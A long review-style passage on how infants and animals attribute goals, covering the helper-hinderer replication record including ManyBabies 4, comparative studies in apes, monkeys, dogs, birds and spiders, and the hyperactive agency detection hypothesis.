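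*Questioning the nature and origins of the "social agent" concept* (2024) objects to Spelke's proposal on empirical and theoretical grounds, and suggests that infants may have a dedicated mechanism, independent of language, for representing interactions that involve objects. An experiment on giving illustrates what such a mechanism might do. In *Minimal Cues of Possession Transfer Compel Infants to Ascribe the Goal*, infants watched an animated agent push an object along a corridor on its way to a second object. The pushed object ended up beside either another agent or something inanimate. The presence of a possible recipient was apparently enough for infants to see the push as giving, even though the agent could equally have been heading for the second object. This would refute Spelke's proposal only if the infants were too young to have begun learning words, and infants begin to learn some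 common words well before they speak.

### A learner with no body

The two views make different predictions about a learner that can only watch, such as a computer program trained on video. If infants understand goals by recognising their own attempts in other people, a program that has never tried to get anything lacks what it needs to understand them. It might learn that hands usually end up at toys and predict familiar scenes well, but it should fail to predict what an unfamiliar agent will do when it meets an unfamiliar obstacle.

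On the core knowledge view, a program's obstacle is lacking the right starting concepts, not lacking a body. A program that began with ideas of cause, cost and goal should learn what a new agent wants from a handful of examples, as the three-month-olds did from at most 14 reaches. Without those ideas, it should need far more examples or learn some superficial regularity instead.

The natural abstraction hypothesis suggests that a general learner could acquire the concept by watching alone, which neither prediction allows for. The experiments on three-month-olds do not rule this out, because the infants had been watching people since birth. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) built a computer model that falls between the positions. It started out able to detect "movers", things that set other things in motion, and used this simple ability to learn what hands look like and where people are looking.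 The model had no body and very little built-in knowledge, but recognising a hand does not amount to knowing what it is reaching for.

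## The helper and hinderer puppets: how well infant findings replicate

Comparing a computer program with infants makes sense only if the infants can do what researchers report, and much of the evidence comes from studies of 20 or 30 babies. Researchers have tested on a much larger scale the famous claim that babies prefer a character who helps another to one who hinders it, and the results did not confirm it. How much this should lower confidence in the findings about goals depends on what the two kinds of experiment have in common.

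### The climber on the hill

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), showed six- and ten-month-old infants a wooden circle with large googly eyes that repeatedly tried to climb a hill. Sometimes a helper, such as a triangle, pushed it up, and sometimes a hinderer, such as a square, pushed it down. When the infants could then choose between the two, 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. If they had reached at random, the chance of at least 14 out of 16 would have been about 0.2%, and of 12 out of 12 about 0.02%.

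The infants might simply have liked the character that pushed things upwards, so in a control experiment the two characters pushed a ball that had no eyes and never moved by itself. Pushing this ball uphill doesn't help it, because it isn't trying to get anywhere. Infants who watched this showed no preference. In other comparisons, infants preferred the helper to a neutral character and the neutral character to the hinderer, so they seemed both to like helping and to dislike hindering.

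Hamlin and her colleagues took the infants' young age as support for the view that social evaluation is a biological adaptation. Their result also bears on whether infants attribute goals, since an infant who likes the helper for helping must have some idea of what the climber is trying to do.

### Bounces and failed replications

Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012) noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top of the hill but not when the hinderer pushed it to the bottom. When they varied when it bounced, infants chose the helper if the climber bounced at the top and the hinderer if it bounced at the bottom. Perhaps infants liked whichever character was paired with the bouncing.

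Hamlin replied in 2015 that the climber in the new films did not look as if it wanted to go up. *Infants' Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents* (Margoni and Surian, 2018) summarises the changes that brought the preference back. The climber's pupils were fixed so that it looked uphill, its speed varied so that its climbs looked more deliberate than its descents, and it did not move on its own after the final push. These details ought to matter if infants care about the climber's goal, because they show what the goal is. But this also makes failed replications easy to explain away, because some detail nearly always differs from the original.

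That explanation works less well for Salvadori and colleagues (2015), who used the same stimuli and procedure as an earlier study by Hamlin and Wynn and found no preference in nine-month-olds. Margoni and Surian list three unpublished failures and another published one, in which long sessions and equipment for recording brain activity may have tired the babies. Hamlin co-authored two of the unpublished studies, so her own results were not all positive either.

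Margoni and Surian pooled 61 results from 26 studies, with 1,244 children between 4 and 32 months old. They estimated that 68% chose the helpful, generous or fair character, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 72%. The proportion was 70% in published studies and 64% in unpublished ones. Hamlin's laboratories produced 30 of the 61 results.

Margoni and Surian also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to reach journals more often than negative ones. The bias is more damaging because many of these studies tested just 16 infants. Suppose that 64% of infants prefer the helper. With 16 infants, the usual two-sided test at the 5% level requires at least 13 to choose the same character, and the chance that 13 or more will choose the helper is only about 12%. Any study that reaches this threshold will report a preference of at least 81%. If researchers published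 only those studies, readers would think the preference was far stronger than it is.

Later estimates vary according to which studies and measures they include.

| Analysis | What it covers | Share preferring the helpful character |
|---|---|---|
| Hamlin and colleagues | 28 infants in the main experiment | 93% |
| Margoni and Surian | 61 results, 1,244 children | 68% |
| Tan | Manual tasks, including studies up to 2023 | 58% |
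| *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* | 181 results, 4,036 infants, manual choices and looking | 64% |

In an informal online write-up, *Prosocial evaluation*, Tan (2024) calculated that a study would need 224 infants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 58% preference. No study in the analysis came close to that size. Effects were larger for live shows than for films, and larger for giving and taking than for helping and hindering. Hamlin's laboratories tended to report larger effects than others, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.094).

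*Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a preprint that updates the 2018 analysis, reports no sign of publication bias. But it also reports smaller effects in studies with more infants, a pattern that publication bias usually produces. The pattern could also arise because small studies are easier to run carefully and in person, and pooling the results cannot show which explanation is right. A large study with a plan fixed in advance can avoid the problem.

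### ManyBabies 4

ManyBabies is a consortium of laboratories that run infant studies to a common plan. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports its fourth project, on which Hamlin was the senior author. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis. The laboratories showed the hill scene on video so that infants everywhere would see the same thing. Some infants saw a climber with eyes, and others saw an inanimate object pushed up and down the hill.

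In the social condition, 49.34% of infants chose the helper, and in the nonsocial condition, 55.85% chose the character that pushed the object up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50% or from the other. Given the total of 567 infants, the percentages correspond to 149 of 302 and 148 of 265. If the infants' choices were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the social condition runs from about 44% to 55%. The estimates of 64% and 68% are well above this range, and Tan's 58% is a little above it.

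Lucca and colleagues concluded that the preference in this experiment is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or does not exist. Three features of the study might have hidden a real preference.

The use of videos is the most plausible of the three explanations. The infants in Hamlin's original study watched wooden characters move on a real hill, and the two recent analyses both found that the format made a difference. Babies may care less about small figures on a screen, or find it harder to connect them with the objects they can later pick up. But format cannot be the whole explanation, since Salvadori and colleagues used the earlier stimuli and procedure and still found no effect. The laboratories that used live shows may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to format.

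The analysis excluded 451 of the 1,018 infants (44%). Experimenters commonly exclude babies who cry, stop watching, or take neither character or both. If the excluded infants were the ones who understood the show best, the results would underestimate the preference, but there is no obvious reason to expect that. Tan found no reliable relationship between a study's results and how many infants it excluded for choosing neither or both characters.

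Some infants may also have watched too little to understand the scene. Lucca and colleagues originally reported that infants who habituated to the show before the choice were more likely to choose the helper or upward pusher than infants who didn't (53.29% compared with 49.21%). They later published a correction because the statistic described only the nonsocial condition, where there was nobody to help. Across both conditions there was no reliable effect. The nonsocial and combined estimates imply that in the social condition, infants who habituated were if anything slightly less likely to choose the helper. So there is little reason to think that a more attentive group would have shown the preference.

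The third possibility is that the babies were too young. A commentary on the study in PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates* suggests that they may not have had enough time to learn about right and wrong. If the preference develops late, older children should show it more strongly, but none of the three pooled analyses, which included children up to at least two and a half years old, found a reliable change with age.

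Michael Frank, who founded ManyBabies, accepted that the original finding may have been wrong but warned that "we shouldn't be so quick to jump to conclusions" (quoted in PsyPost). Infants might still prefer helpers in live shows or when helping means giving. But the best test so far does not support the 2007 claim that most six- and ten-month-olds prefer the helper on the hill.

### Why the failure says little about goals

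If Hamlin and her colleagues are right about why babies choose the helper, a baby must see that the climber is trying to reach the top and recognise that one character helps it get there while the other hinders it. The baby must also remember which character did which, like the helper better, and reach for the one it likes. A baby that fails at any of these steps will choose at random.

Suppose each of these five steps succeeds in 70% of infants, independently of the others. Then about 17% of infants (0.7⁵) would complete all five. If the rest chose at random, about 58% of all the infants would choose the helper, which happens to match Tan's estimate. The 70% figure is invented, but the example shows that most infants could understand the climber's goal even if few preferred the helper for helping.

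The ManyBabies result is still slight evidence against goal attribution. If a clear preference for the helper would have supported the idea that infants understand the climber's goal, the lack of one must count against it. It counts only a little because infants could fail to show the preference for many other reasons.

An infant can expect a hand to go after the same toy again without liking or disliking anybody, but judging a helper requires some idea of what the other person needs help with. Young infants find it very hard to understand actions that are steps towards a further goal, such as opening a box to get at a toy. Woo and Spelke (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, therefore predict that if infants use the goal to judge the helper, their judgement of the same helpful act should change once they understand such plans.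 An infant who doesn't favour somebody who opens the right box may have misunderstood the plan or may not care about helpfulness, and the choice alone won't show which.

The two kinds of experiment also use different measures. The hill experiment records a single choice by the baby between two objects, whereas the goal experiments record looking time. Tan found a larger average effect in looking-time studies of helping and fairness (0.57 standard deviations) than in choice studies, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Looking time might be more sensitive, but researchers also make more decisions when analysing it, which may inflate the results.

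### How well the findings on goals hold up

Kunin and colleagues' pooled analysis of looking times gives the broadest picture of the findings on goals. It combines experiments on agents, such as the one with the ball and the barrier, with experiments on physical objects, such as one with a ball that floats in mid-air. The infants were three to 12 months old. On average, they looked 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event than at the expected one, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.37).

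To separate surprise from visual novelty, Kunin and colleagues also compared how long infants looked at an expected but visually new event and at the last showing of the familiar one. Infants looked at the new event 1.7 seconds longer, or 0.24 standard deviations. The surprise effect was similar in size. The novelty effect was larger in experiments that repeated the familiar event until infants lost interest, while the surprise effect did not depend on this. The surprise effect was smaller in studies of older infants, while the novelty effect was about the same at every age. If infants looked longer at surprising events only because they were visually new, the two effects should have varied together.

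Publication bias may have inflated this estimate too. Kunin and colleagues tested for it in two ways. First, they checked whether imprecise studies reported unusually large effects, as they would if small studies with disappointing results were missing, and they found this pattern for surprise. Second, they estimated whether statistically significant results were more likely than others to appear in the dataset, and they found no evidence that they were.

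A more basic limitation is that the experiments were small, with an average of 25 infants across the 76 studies. If an infant's looking times at the two events are moderately correlated (about 0.5), an experiment would need roughly 95 infants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. With 25 infants, the chance is only about one in four. Individual effects may be larger than the average, so some of these experiments were probably more sensitive. Even so, a single success or failure with 20 babies is weak evidence, and a long series of small studies that nearly all succeed is a little suspicious.

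Much of this work also comes from a few researchers. Papers with Luo or Liu as first author supplied 43 of the dataset's 107 studies, counting control conditions, and Liu also co-wrote the pooled analysis. This doesn't indicate poor work, and Kunin and colleagues included unpublished studies and made their data public. But Hamlin's laboratories had similarly produced half the results in the 2018 analysis of helping, and the preference for helpers became harder to find as other laboratories began testing for it.

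Most repetitions of the goal experiments, including Liu and Spelke's, have tested new babies with a different display. Success with different displays is better evidence for a general expectation than success with the same display twice. But if a new display fails, the researcher can blame the display and may never publish the result. A failure is much harder to dismiss when many laboratories repeat the same procedure exactly, as they did in ManyBabies.

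The infant findings described so far therefore vary a good deal in reliability. The order below is a judgement based on how many separate experiments found an effect, how directly they tested the claim, and whether any serious attempt to find the effect failed. It does not reflect how much the findings would matter if true.

| Claim | Results in favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the first year, infants look longer at events that break expectations about objects and agents | 76 pooled studies, 1,899 infants | Some signs of publication bias, and no separate figure for agents |
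| Infants of nine to 12 months expect agents to act efficiently | Several experiments with different displays | Small groups |
| Infants of about six months expect a person to reach for the same object again | Several experiments, with controls for inanimate rods and claws | Small groups, and disagreement about what counts as an agent |
| Newborns prefer biological motion | Several studies, and a similar preference in chicks | Méary and colleagues found longer looks at non-biological motion |
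| Three-month-olds can work out goals when the evidence is clear | Experiments by a closely connected group of researchers, including a repetition of one key result | Few independent tests, and competing explanations |
| Newborns prefer an object that speeds up and then slows down | One group of 13 babies, and a similar result in chicks | Three other patterns of speed had no effect |
| Infants of six to ten months prefer the helper on the hill | The 2007 study and some later ones | No preference among the 302 infants in the ManyBabies social condition |

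The helper preference ranks last, even though far more researchers have studied it than have studied newborns' responses to changes of speed, because it has failed a severe test and the newborn finding has only had weak ones. The findings ranked above it are not all equally well tested, and some might also shrink or disappear in a study of several hundred babies.

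## Goal attribution in apes, monkeys, dogs, birds and spiders

Psychologists have adapted the infant experiments for other animals, often with even smaller groups. If only people and their closest relatives have the concept of an agent, it could be a peculiarity of one evolutionary branch, but if more distantly related animals have it too, evolution or learning could have produced it more than once. Some animals respond to animacy without any sign of attributing goals, and others seem to attribute goals but not beliefs.

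### Apes

Chimpanzees and bonobos diverged from the human line about seven million years ago. Torabian and Grossman describe an experiment in which Uller (2004) gave the test with the ball and the barrier to only four infant chimpanzees, aged five to 11 months. Once the barrier was gone, they looked at the needless jump for an average of 6.0 seconds and at the direct path for 2.4. In the control condition, in which the barrier had never been in the way, the same chimpanzees looked longer at the direct path (5.7 seconds versus 2.7).

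This reversal would be expected if the chimpanzees had understood the reason for the jump. But with only four animals, one unusual chimpanzee could have changed the result, and Uller had already retracted an earlier version with adults because trial lengths had varied. These chimpanzees had also seen plenty of human action, since people had raised them from birth.

In further evidence of goal attribution, Kano and Call (2014) tracked the eyes of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and found that the apes treated people's actions as goal-directed, according to *Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour in dogs* (Gedai, Miklósi and Abdai, 2026). Krupenye and Hare showed bonobos a film of shapes with eyes, in which one character helped another and one hindered it. The bonobos preferred the hinderer. Torabian and Grossman point out that bonobos also choose dominant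 individuals over subordinates in real life, so they may have chosen the hinderer because it seemed dominant. The bonobos could evidently tell the two characters apart, but their preference alone doesn't show that they understood what the helped character was trying to do.

The evidence on beliefs is more recent. For many years, experiments found no reliable sign that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans understand false beliefs, according to *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017). Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) then tried anticipatory looking, a method developed for infants who cannot yet talk. It records where a viewer looks just before an actor does something. Typically, the actor sees where an object is, and then somebody moves it without the actor's knowledge. A viewer who understands the actor's mistake should look towards where the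 actor last saw the object.

The apes passed the 2016 false-belief test. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, noted that researchers had previously thought nonhuman animals could not understand false beliefs. In the helping experiment, apes also distinguished true from false beliefs when they could help a person. This matters because helping requires an action, whereas the 2016 result depends on brief glances.

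### Monkeys

Wood and colleagues (2007) reported in *Perception of Rational, Goal-Directed Action in Nonhuman Primates* that cotton-top tamarins, rhesus macaques and chimpanzees take account of the constraints on a person's action when they infer its goal. In one test, after a person touched one of two containers with an elbow, the animals tended to investigate that container if the person's hands were full, but not if they were free. Infants seemed to reason similarly when they saw a woman switch on a light with her forehead. However, Harvard later found the senior researcher, Marc Hauser, responsible for scientific misconduct, so independent tests are especially valuable.

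In a much larger study, *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Woodward's test to 97 male macaques (38 Barbary and 59 rhesus). The monkeys lived in natural social groups in a British park and on an island off Puerto Rico. Each saw a person strain to reach one of two objects, and the objects then changed places.

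The monkeys looked for 2.99 seconds when the person switched objects and 2.79 seconds when she did not. This difference was significant at the 5% level only after Schwob and colleagues combined the two species and adjusted for the monkeys' greater interest in one pair of objects. On a score with the same adjustment, 60 of the 97 monkeys looked relatively longer when the person switched, compared with about 48 expected by chance. The effect may be small because the monkeys saw only one reach before each test. Woo and colleagues' work with three-month-olds suggests that a single reach leaves it unclear whether the person wants the object or the place.

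The same monkeys did better in a test of knowledge. A person watched a piece of fruit move into one of two boxes, then reached into that box or the empty one. The 95 monkeys who completed this test looked for 4.00 seconds when the person reached into the empty box and 2.89 seconds when the person reached into the correct one, and the difference was reliable in each species. Macaques may therefore keep track of what people have seen more readily than what people want. The researchers did not test whether macaques understand false beliefs, because there was no evidence that they do.

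Monkeys seem to attribute goals most readily to things that look like animals. Two studies found that marmosets looked longer when another marmoset, or a robot resembling one, unexpectedly abandoned its goal, but not when a black box did. Infants, by contrast, attribute goals to boxes by five months if the boxes move by themselves.

Tests with moving shapes have produced conflicting results. Atsumi, Koda and Masataka (2017), in *Goal attribution to inanimate moving objects by Japanese macaques*, trained two macaques to distinguish a chase between two dots from random movement. The monkeys chose the most highly correlated pairs of dots only at chance level, so they were not simply choosing dots whose paths were closely correlated. They also still recognised the chase when the control display kept the dots at the same distances, so they were not relying on how close together the dots were.

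The difficulty is that, over thousands of rewarded training trials, a monkey can learn that a certain kind of movement brings food without thinking that one dot wants to catch another. For this reason, *No evidence that monkeys attribute mental states to animated shapes* (2021) showed monkeys videos in the style of Heider and Simmel without training them. The result was negative, but the videos, like adults' descriptions, concern rich social stories, and a monkey could miss the story and still recognise a simple pursuit.

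### Dogs

Dogs respond to several animacy cues. In *Pupil size changes reveal dogs' sensitivity to motion cues* (2022), Völter and Huber found that dogs' pupils changed size when an object started moving by itself or varied its speed, but not when a person dropped the object or it moved at a constant speed. The dogs' looking times usually did not differ.

Dogs also distinguish a chase from unrelated movement. In *Novel approach to study the perception of animacy in dogs* (2017), Abdai, Baño Terencio and Miklósi showed 24 dogs two remote-controlled cars, one chasing the other round a room, and two cars that moved independently. The two displays had about the same number of accelerations and sharp turns. They then put one car from each display in the room, each with a tennis ball attached, and released the dog. At any given moment, a dog's first approach to the car from the chase was about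 4.4 times as likely as its first approach to the other car. Whether the car had been the chaser or the one chased made no difference.

Abdai and colleagues concluded that the dogs recognised animacy, and made no claim about goals. They suggested that the dogs may have associated both chases and balls with play. All the dogs saw the same chase and the same independent routes, so they might have liked something specific to that chase.

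On a screen, however, dogs looked less and less at a chase and increasingly at shapes that moved independently. Humans did the same (Abdai, Ferdinandy and colleagues, *Perception of animacy in dogs and humans*, 2017). The researchers suggest that viewers recognised the chase quickly and turned to the more puzzling display. This is awkward, because they also take approaching a chase as a sign of recognition. In *Perception of animate motion in dogs* (2025), Abdai accepts that dogs may be responding to something else, such as how predictable the movements are. Lemaire and colleagues faced the same difficulty when chicks preferred the less predictable discs.

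Breeding seems to have little effect on this response. According to *Selection for specific behavioural traits does not influence preference of chasing motion* (2022), dogs bred to chase did not differ overall from dogs bred to retrieve. Abdai, Uccheddu and colleagues (2022) found in *Chasing perception in domestic cats and dogs* that cats also distinguish the two displays but react differently from dogs.

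Three studies have tested whether dogs attribute goals, and each produced a different pattern. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2014) used a live version of Woodward's test. Dogs looked longer when a person approached a new object than when the person took a new route, but they showed no such difference when the actor was a black box that an experimenter pushed with a hidden stick. Lonardo and colleagues (2024) showed dogs videos and found no sign that they expected either a person or an inanimate actor to keep going to the same object. If anything, the dogs expected both to return to the same place.

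Gedai and colleagues tested 80 dogs in four groups of 20. The first group began by watching a woman walk round the room. The second saw a car or small robot come and stay when a person told it to, and the third saw one start, stop and change speed by itself. For the fourth group, screens hid when the car or robot started, stopped and turned. Each dog then watched its actor approach the same one of two objects ten times before the experimenters swapped the objects.

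Dogs in all four groups looked more at the usual object before the actor turned, even though that object was now on the other side, and again when the actor followed its old route to the wrong object. If dogs attributed goals only to things that look alive, the fourth group should have behaved differently. But as Gedai and colleagues explain, the actor in that group also started and turned by itself in full view during the ten approaches, so the dogs had good reason to start treating it as an agent.

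Another weakness is that the dogs often looked at neither object. In the statistical model, this accounted for about 81% of the measurements from the first test. The ten visits also draw attention to an object, so a dog might keep looking at it without expecting the actor to go there. A useful control would draw attention to the object ten times in another way, such as by shining a light on it. Overall, there is good evidence that dogs notice animacy, and some evidence that they attribute goals.

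### Birds

The experiments on newly hatched chicks concern animacy, and studies of pigeons have revealed little about goal attribution. Goto, Lea and Dittrich (2002) trained pigeons to distinguish apparently intentional movement from random movement. Abdai and colleagues judged in 2017 that neither this study nor a similar one on squirrel monkeys convincingly showed that the animals had perceived the interaction between the moving shapes. *Local Dot Motion, Not Global Configuration, Determines Dogs' Preference for Point-Light Displays* lists pigeons, rats, baboons and dolphins among the many species that have been trained to recognise biological motion. Such training shows that a bird can see the difference, but not that the difference would matter to it without training.

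Studies of corvids, the family that includes crows, ravens and jays, have mostly tested what birds know about what others can see. Emery and Clayton (2001) found that scrub jays often moved hidden food to a new place if another jay had watched them hide it. Only jays that had stolen food did this. In an experiment by Bugnyar and colleagues (2016), ravens learned to look through a peephole into the next room. When they later heard recordings of another raven coming from that room, they hid food as if a rival were watching, but only if the peephole was open.

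Corvids therefore seem to track what a competitor can see, which is closer to attributing knowledge than attributing goals. A jay that protects its food from a thief may also expect the thief to want the food, but neither experiment tested whether the birds expect a particular rival to keep pursuing the same thing when circumstances change.

### Spiders and mantises

Jumping spiders hunt by sight and have eight eyes. The large front pair sees fine detail in a narrow area, and the others cover nearly everything around the spider. When a side eye detects something moving, the spider turns its whole body to inspect it with the front pair. De Agrò, Rößler and colleagues (2021) used this response in *Perception of biological motion by jumping spiders* to find out what interests the spiders.

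The researchers held each of 60 spiders in place above a ball that floated on a stream of air. When the spider tried to turn, its legs turned the ball instead. Two displays then entered a computer screen from opposite sides. In one comparison, the dots on one side moved like the joints of a walking spider, and the dots on the other moved at random. They also used a scrambled walker, like the scrambled hen in the chick experiments.

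The spiders turned more towards the random dots than towards either the normal or the scrambled walker, and showed no preference between the two walkers. They also turned more towards a plain moving ellipse than towards a realistic silhouette of a spider. Chicks and newborn babies prefer both kinds of walker to random movement, and De Agrò and colleagues had expected the same of the spiders. They suggested afterwards that the side eyes had already identified the walker, so the spider used its sharper eyes to examine what it could not identify.

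A follow-up, *Eye-specific detection and a multi-eye integration model of biological motion perception* (2024), tested part of this explanation by covering some of the spiders' eyes. With only the front side pair uncovered, spiders turned more towards the biological display, reversing their earlier preference. With only the rear side pair, they had no preference. The researchers propose that the front side eyes do not register random dots, while the rear pair detects any movement. A spider with all its eyes uncovered would then notice both displays but could identify only one. *Biological point-light displays scanning by the principal eyes of a jumping spider* (2025), a preprint, adds that the large front eyes scan dots differently depending on how the dots move and whether they suggest a coherent shape.

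Other arthropods respond to animacy cues when they hunt. De Agrò, Galpayage Dona and Vallortigara (2024), in *Seeing life in the teeming world*, describe praying mantises that struck more often at an artificial caterpillar the more its head moved, but less often when its head and back moved together. Mantises also stalk and attack shapes that move along their longer axis more than shapes that move across it. The review emphasises that such a "life detector" needs no understanding of what being alive means, and a spider or mantis can use one to catch prey without understanding the prey's goals.

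### Goals or rules about behaviour?

Sceptics such as the psychologists Daniel Povinelli and Cecilia Heyes argue that animals may pass tests of social understanding by learning rules about behaviour. For example, subordinate chimpanzees tend to go for food that a dominant rival cannot see. They might understand that the rival doesn't know about the food, or they might only be following a rule to avoid any food that a dominant animal has looked at.

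Kaminski and colleagues tested this rule, sometimes called the "evil eye" hypothesis, in a game described in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*. Two chimpanzees took turns choosing from three buckets, two of which contained food. Both had seen where one piece of food was hidden, but only one chimpanzee had seen where the other piece went. When the rival had already chosen, out of sight, the better-informed chimpanzee avoided the bucket that both knew about, since the rival had probably emptied it. A chimpanzee that just feared the rival's gaze should have avoided that bucket even when choosing first.

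A sceptic can always propose a more complicated rule, such as "animals search where they last saw something". To exclude such rules, an experimenter has to test the animal in a situation in which it has never seen anyone act. Kano and colleagues (2019) did this for beliefs. Apes became familiar with a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Some learned that it was opaque, and others that they could see through it from close up. Both groups then watched the same film, in which an actor stood behind such a barrier while somebody moved an object. Only the apes who had learned that the barrier was opaque looked towards the place where the actor would wrongly search. They had not seen others use the barrier, so they must have drawn on their own experience of being unable to see through it.

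A similar experiment could test whether dogs attribute goals. One group would walk on a blue mat and learn that it wobbles badly, while another would walk on an identical-looking mat and learn that it is firm. Neither group would see anyone else step on either mat. Each dog would then watch a robot repeatedly approach the same object out of two, even when the objects swapped places between visits. Finally, the experimenter would lay the mat across the direct path to that object and record where the dog looked before the robot set off.

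A dog that merely associates the robot with the object should look at the object, whether it has found the mat wobbly or firm. A dog that expects the robot to reach its goal efficiently should look towards the way round if it has found the mat wobbly, and towards the mat if it has found it firm. A rule about how others behave near blue mats could not explain this difference. The dog might still be looking where it would walk itself. The objects should therefore be of no interest to dogs, and a control group should see a robot that has wandered about without approaching either object.

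The objection is stronger against claims that animals attribute beliefs than against claims that they attribute goals. An observer can connect an action with a goal without attributing a desire to the actor, as Csibra argued about infants. The rule "whatever keeps going to a thing will take the most efficient route to it next time" is about behaviour, but an animal that applied it to unfamiliar actors and obstacles would be attributing goals in the sense that matters for prediction. There is less reason to credit an animal with the concept if its rule covers a narrower range of cases.

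### One origin or several

If chimpanzees, bonobos and humans all attribute goals because their common ancestor did, they count as one case of the ability evolving, however many more of that ancestor's descendants are added. If a distant lineage evolved the ability separately, that is a second case, and much better evidence that the ability is useful to animals with different histories.

Biologists can distinguish whether two species inherited an ability from a common ancestor or evolved it separately by testing the species that branch off in between. If most of those species have the ability, it was probably inherited. If most lack it, separate evolution is more likely than a long series of losses. Differences in how the ability works also suggest separate origins, although descendants can modify an inherited mechanism.

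| Ability | Animals with evidence of it | Most likely history | Tests that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting biological motion | Mammals, birds, fish, jumping spiders | One origin in vertebrates and another in spiders or their ancestors | Insects, molluscs |
| Attributing goals | Humans, other apes, monkeys, perhaps dogs | One origin in primates, with the dogs' history unclear | Lemurs, rodents, wolves |
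| Keeping track of what others have seen | Apes, macaques, corvids | Probably separate origins in primates and birds | Other birds, reptiles |
| Attributing false beliefs | Humans, other great apes | One origin among apes | Gibbons |

Biological motion provides the best case for independent evolution. Since chicks, several mammals and medaka fish all respond to it without training, vertebrates probably inherited the ability from an early ancestor. But the spiders' line separated from the vertebrates' more than 500 million years ago, and most biologists think sharp vision evolved independently in the two groups. De Agrò and colleagues therefore favour separate evolution, but accept that both groups could have inherited some common mechanism. Bodies with rigid parts linked by joints move in much the same way whether the skeleton is inside or outside, so the same kind of detector would be useful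 to both groups.

Goal attribution probably evolved once, or twice if the positive results with dogs hold up. Rodents are more closely related to primates than dogs are, so if dogs and primates inherited goal attribution from a common ancestor, rodents should have it too, unless they lost it. If rodents and lemurs lack it, dogs probably acquired it separately.

Dogs could have acquired goal attribution through domestication, which tests on wolves could help to check, or learned it from years of watching people. Nearly all the tests of goals in the table involved animals that were used to people, and none used animals raised without a chance to watch others act. Newly hatched chicks are the obvious animals for such a test. If every species learned the ability, it would not be inherited, and counting its evolutionary origins would be a mistake.

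## The hyperactive agency detection hypothesis

According to the hyperactive agency detection hypothesis, evolution built a bias into human perception that makes people see agents where there are none. For example, somebody walking home at night might mistake a coat on a fence for a man.

The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie proposed the idea in 1980 and developed it in his book *Faces in the Clouds* (1993). He argued that everything people see or hear is ambiguous, and that they first try to interpret it as a person or animal because agents matter most to them. A hiker who mistakes a bear for a boulder may be killed, whereas the opposite mistake does little harm. Guthrie thought that religion grew out of such mistakes, as when people heard thunder as the anger of a humanlike god.

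The psychologist Justin Barrett (2000) attributed the bias to a specialised mental mechanism, the "hypersensitive agency detection device", which many later writers call "hyperactive". On his account, the device reacts to slight evidence, such as a snapping branch, and a separate ability then credits the supposed agent with beliefs and desires. Barrett (2004) expected the device to be most active when people are hunting or fear that something is hunting them.

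Both writers cite experiments in which people see moving shapes in films as alive, though the makers of such films usually meant the shapes to look like agents.

### The cost of errors

Suppose that a rabbit hears a rustle. If it stays and a predator is there, it loses 100 units. If it runs and nothing is there, it loses 1 unit in effort and missed food. When the chance of a predator is p, staying costs 100p on average and running costs 1 − p. Running therefore pays whenever

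100p > 1 − p, or p > 1/101,

which is just under 1%. More generally, if a miss costs M and a needless flight costs F, the threshold is F / (F + M).

Suppose a needless flight reduces a rabbit's fitness by 1 unit and ignoring a predator reduces it by 100. If predators cause five of every hundred rustles, a rabbit that always runs loses 95 units on needless flights, while one that always stays loses 500. Natural selection should therefore favour the rabbit that always runs, even though 95% of its flights are needless.

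False alarms in behaviour are not evidence of a distorted belief. The rabbit may judge the chance of a predator to be exactly 5% and run because 5% is well above its threshold for fleeing. Similarly, someone who takes an umbrella when there is a 20% chance of rain does not believe that it will rain.

A distorted belief could produce the same behaviour as caution. Imagine a rabbit that runs only when it thinks a predator is more likely than not, but overestimates the odds by a factor of 100. It will run whenever the true odds are higher than 1 to 100, just like a cautious rabbit that estimates the odds correctly and runs at that threshold. The two would behave differently only if they used their estimates for something else. For example, a person with the distorted belief would accept an even bet that a bear was behind a bush, while a person who was only cautious would refuse the bet and still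 walk the other way.

Natural selection is unlikely to favor both the distorted belief and the low threshold. A rabbit with both would run at odds of 1 in 10,000, when it would lose about 0.01 units on average by staying and almost 1 by running. An accurate estimate is also more useful, because the animal can apply a different threshold to each decision. This may explain how people could be so prone to see agents that aren't there and still be accurate enough to hunt large animals in groups, a puzzle that Andersen (2019), in *Predictive coding in agency detection*, takes from an earlier critic. Hunters could do both if they ran from faint signs of a lion but waited for clear signs of a deer before throwing a spear.

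### Do frightened people detect more agents?

To find out whether perception itself is biased, an experimenter has to give the two kinds of error equal consequences. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019) did this in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, using six experiments with 233 people. In four of them, people watched moving dots and said whether a human walker was hidden among them. In another, they listened for a spoken word in white noise. In the last, they judged whether geometrical shapes were moving intentionally.

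The researchers tried to frighten people with pictures of snakes and guns, unsettling music by Penderecki, or a virtual walk through a dark basement. For comparison, people saw less threatening pictures, heard Grieg's "Morning Mood" or explored a virtual desert.

Maij and colleagues measured people's bias with a standard formula,

c = −½ [z(H) + z(A)],

where H is the proportion of trials with an agent on which the person says "yes", A is the proportion of trials without one on which the person says "yes", and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Zero means no bias, a negative score means a bias towards "yes", and a positive score means a bias towards "no". For example, a person who says "yes" on 60% of trials with a walker and 26% of trials without one has a score of about 0.2.

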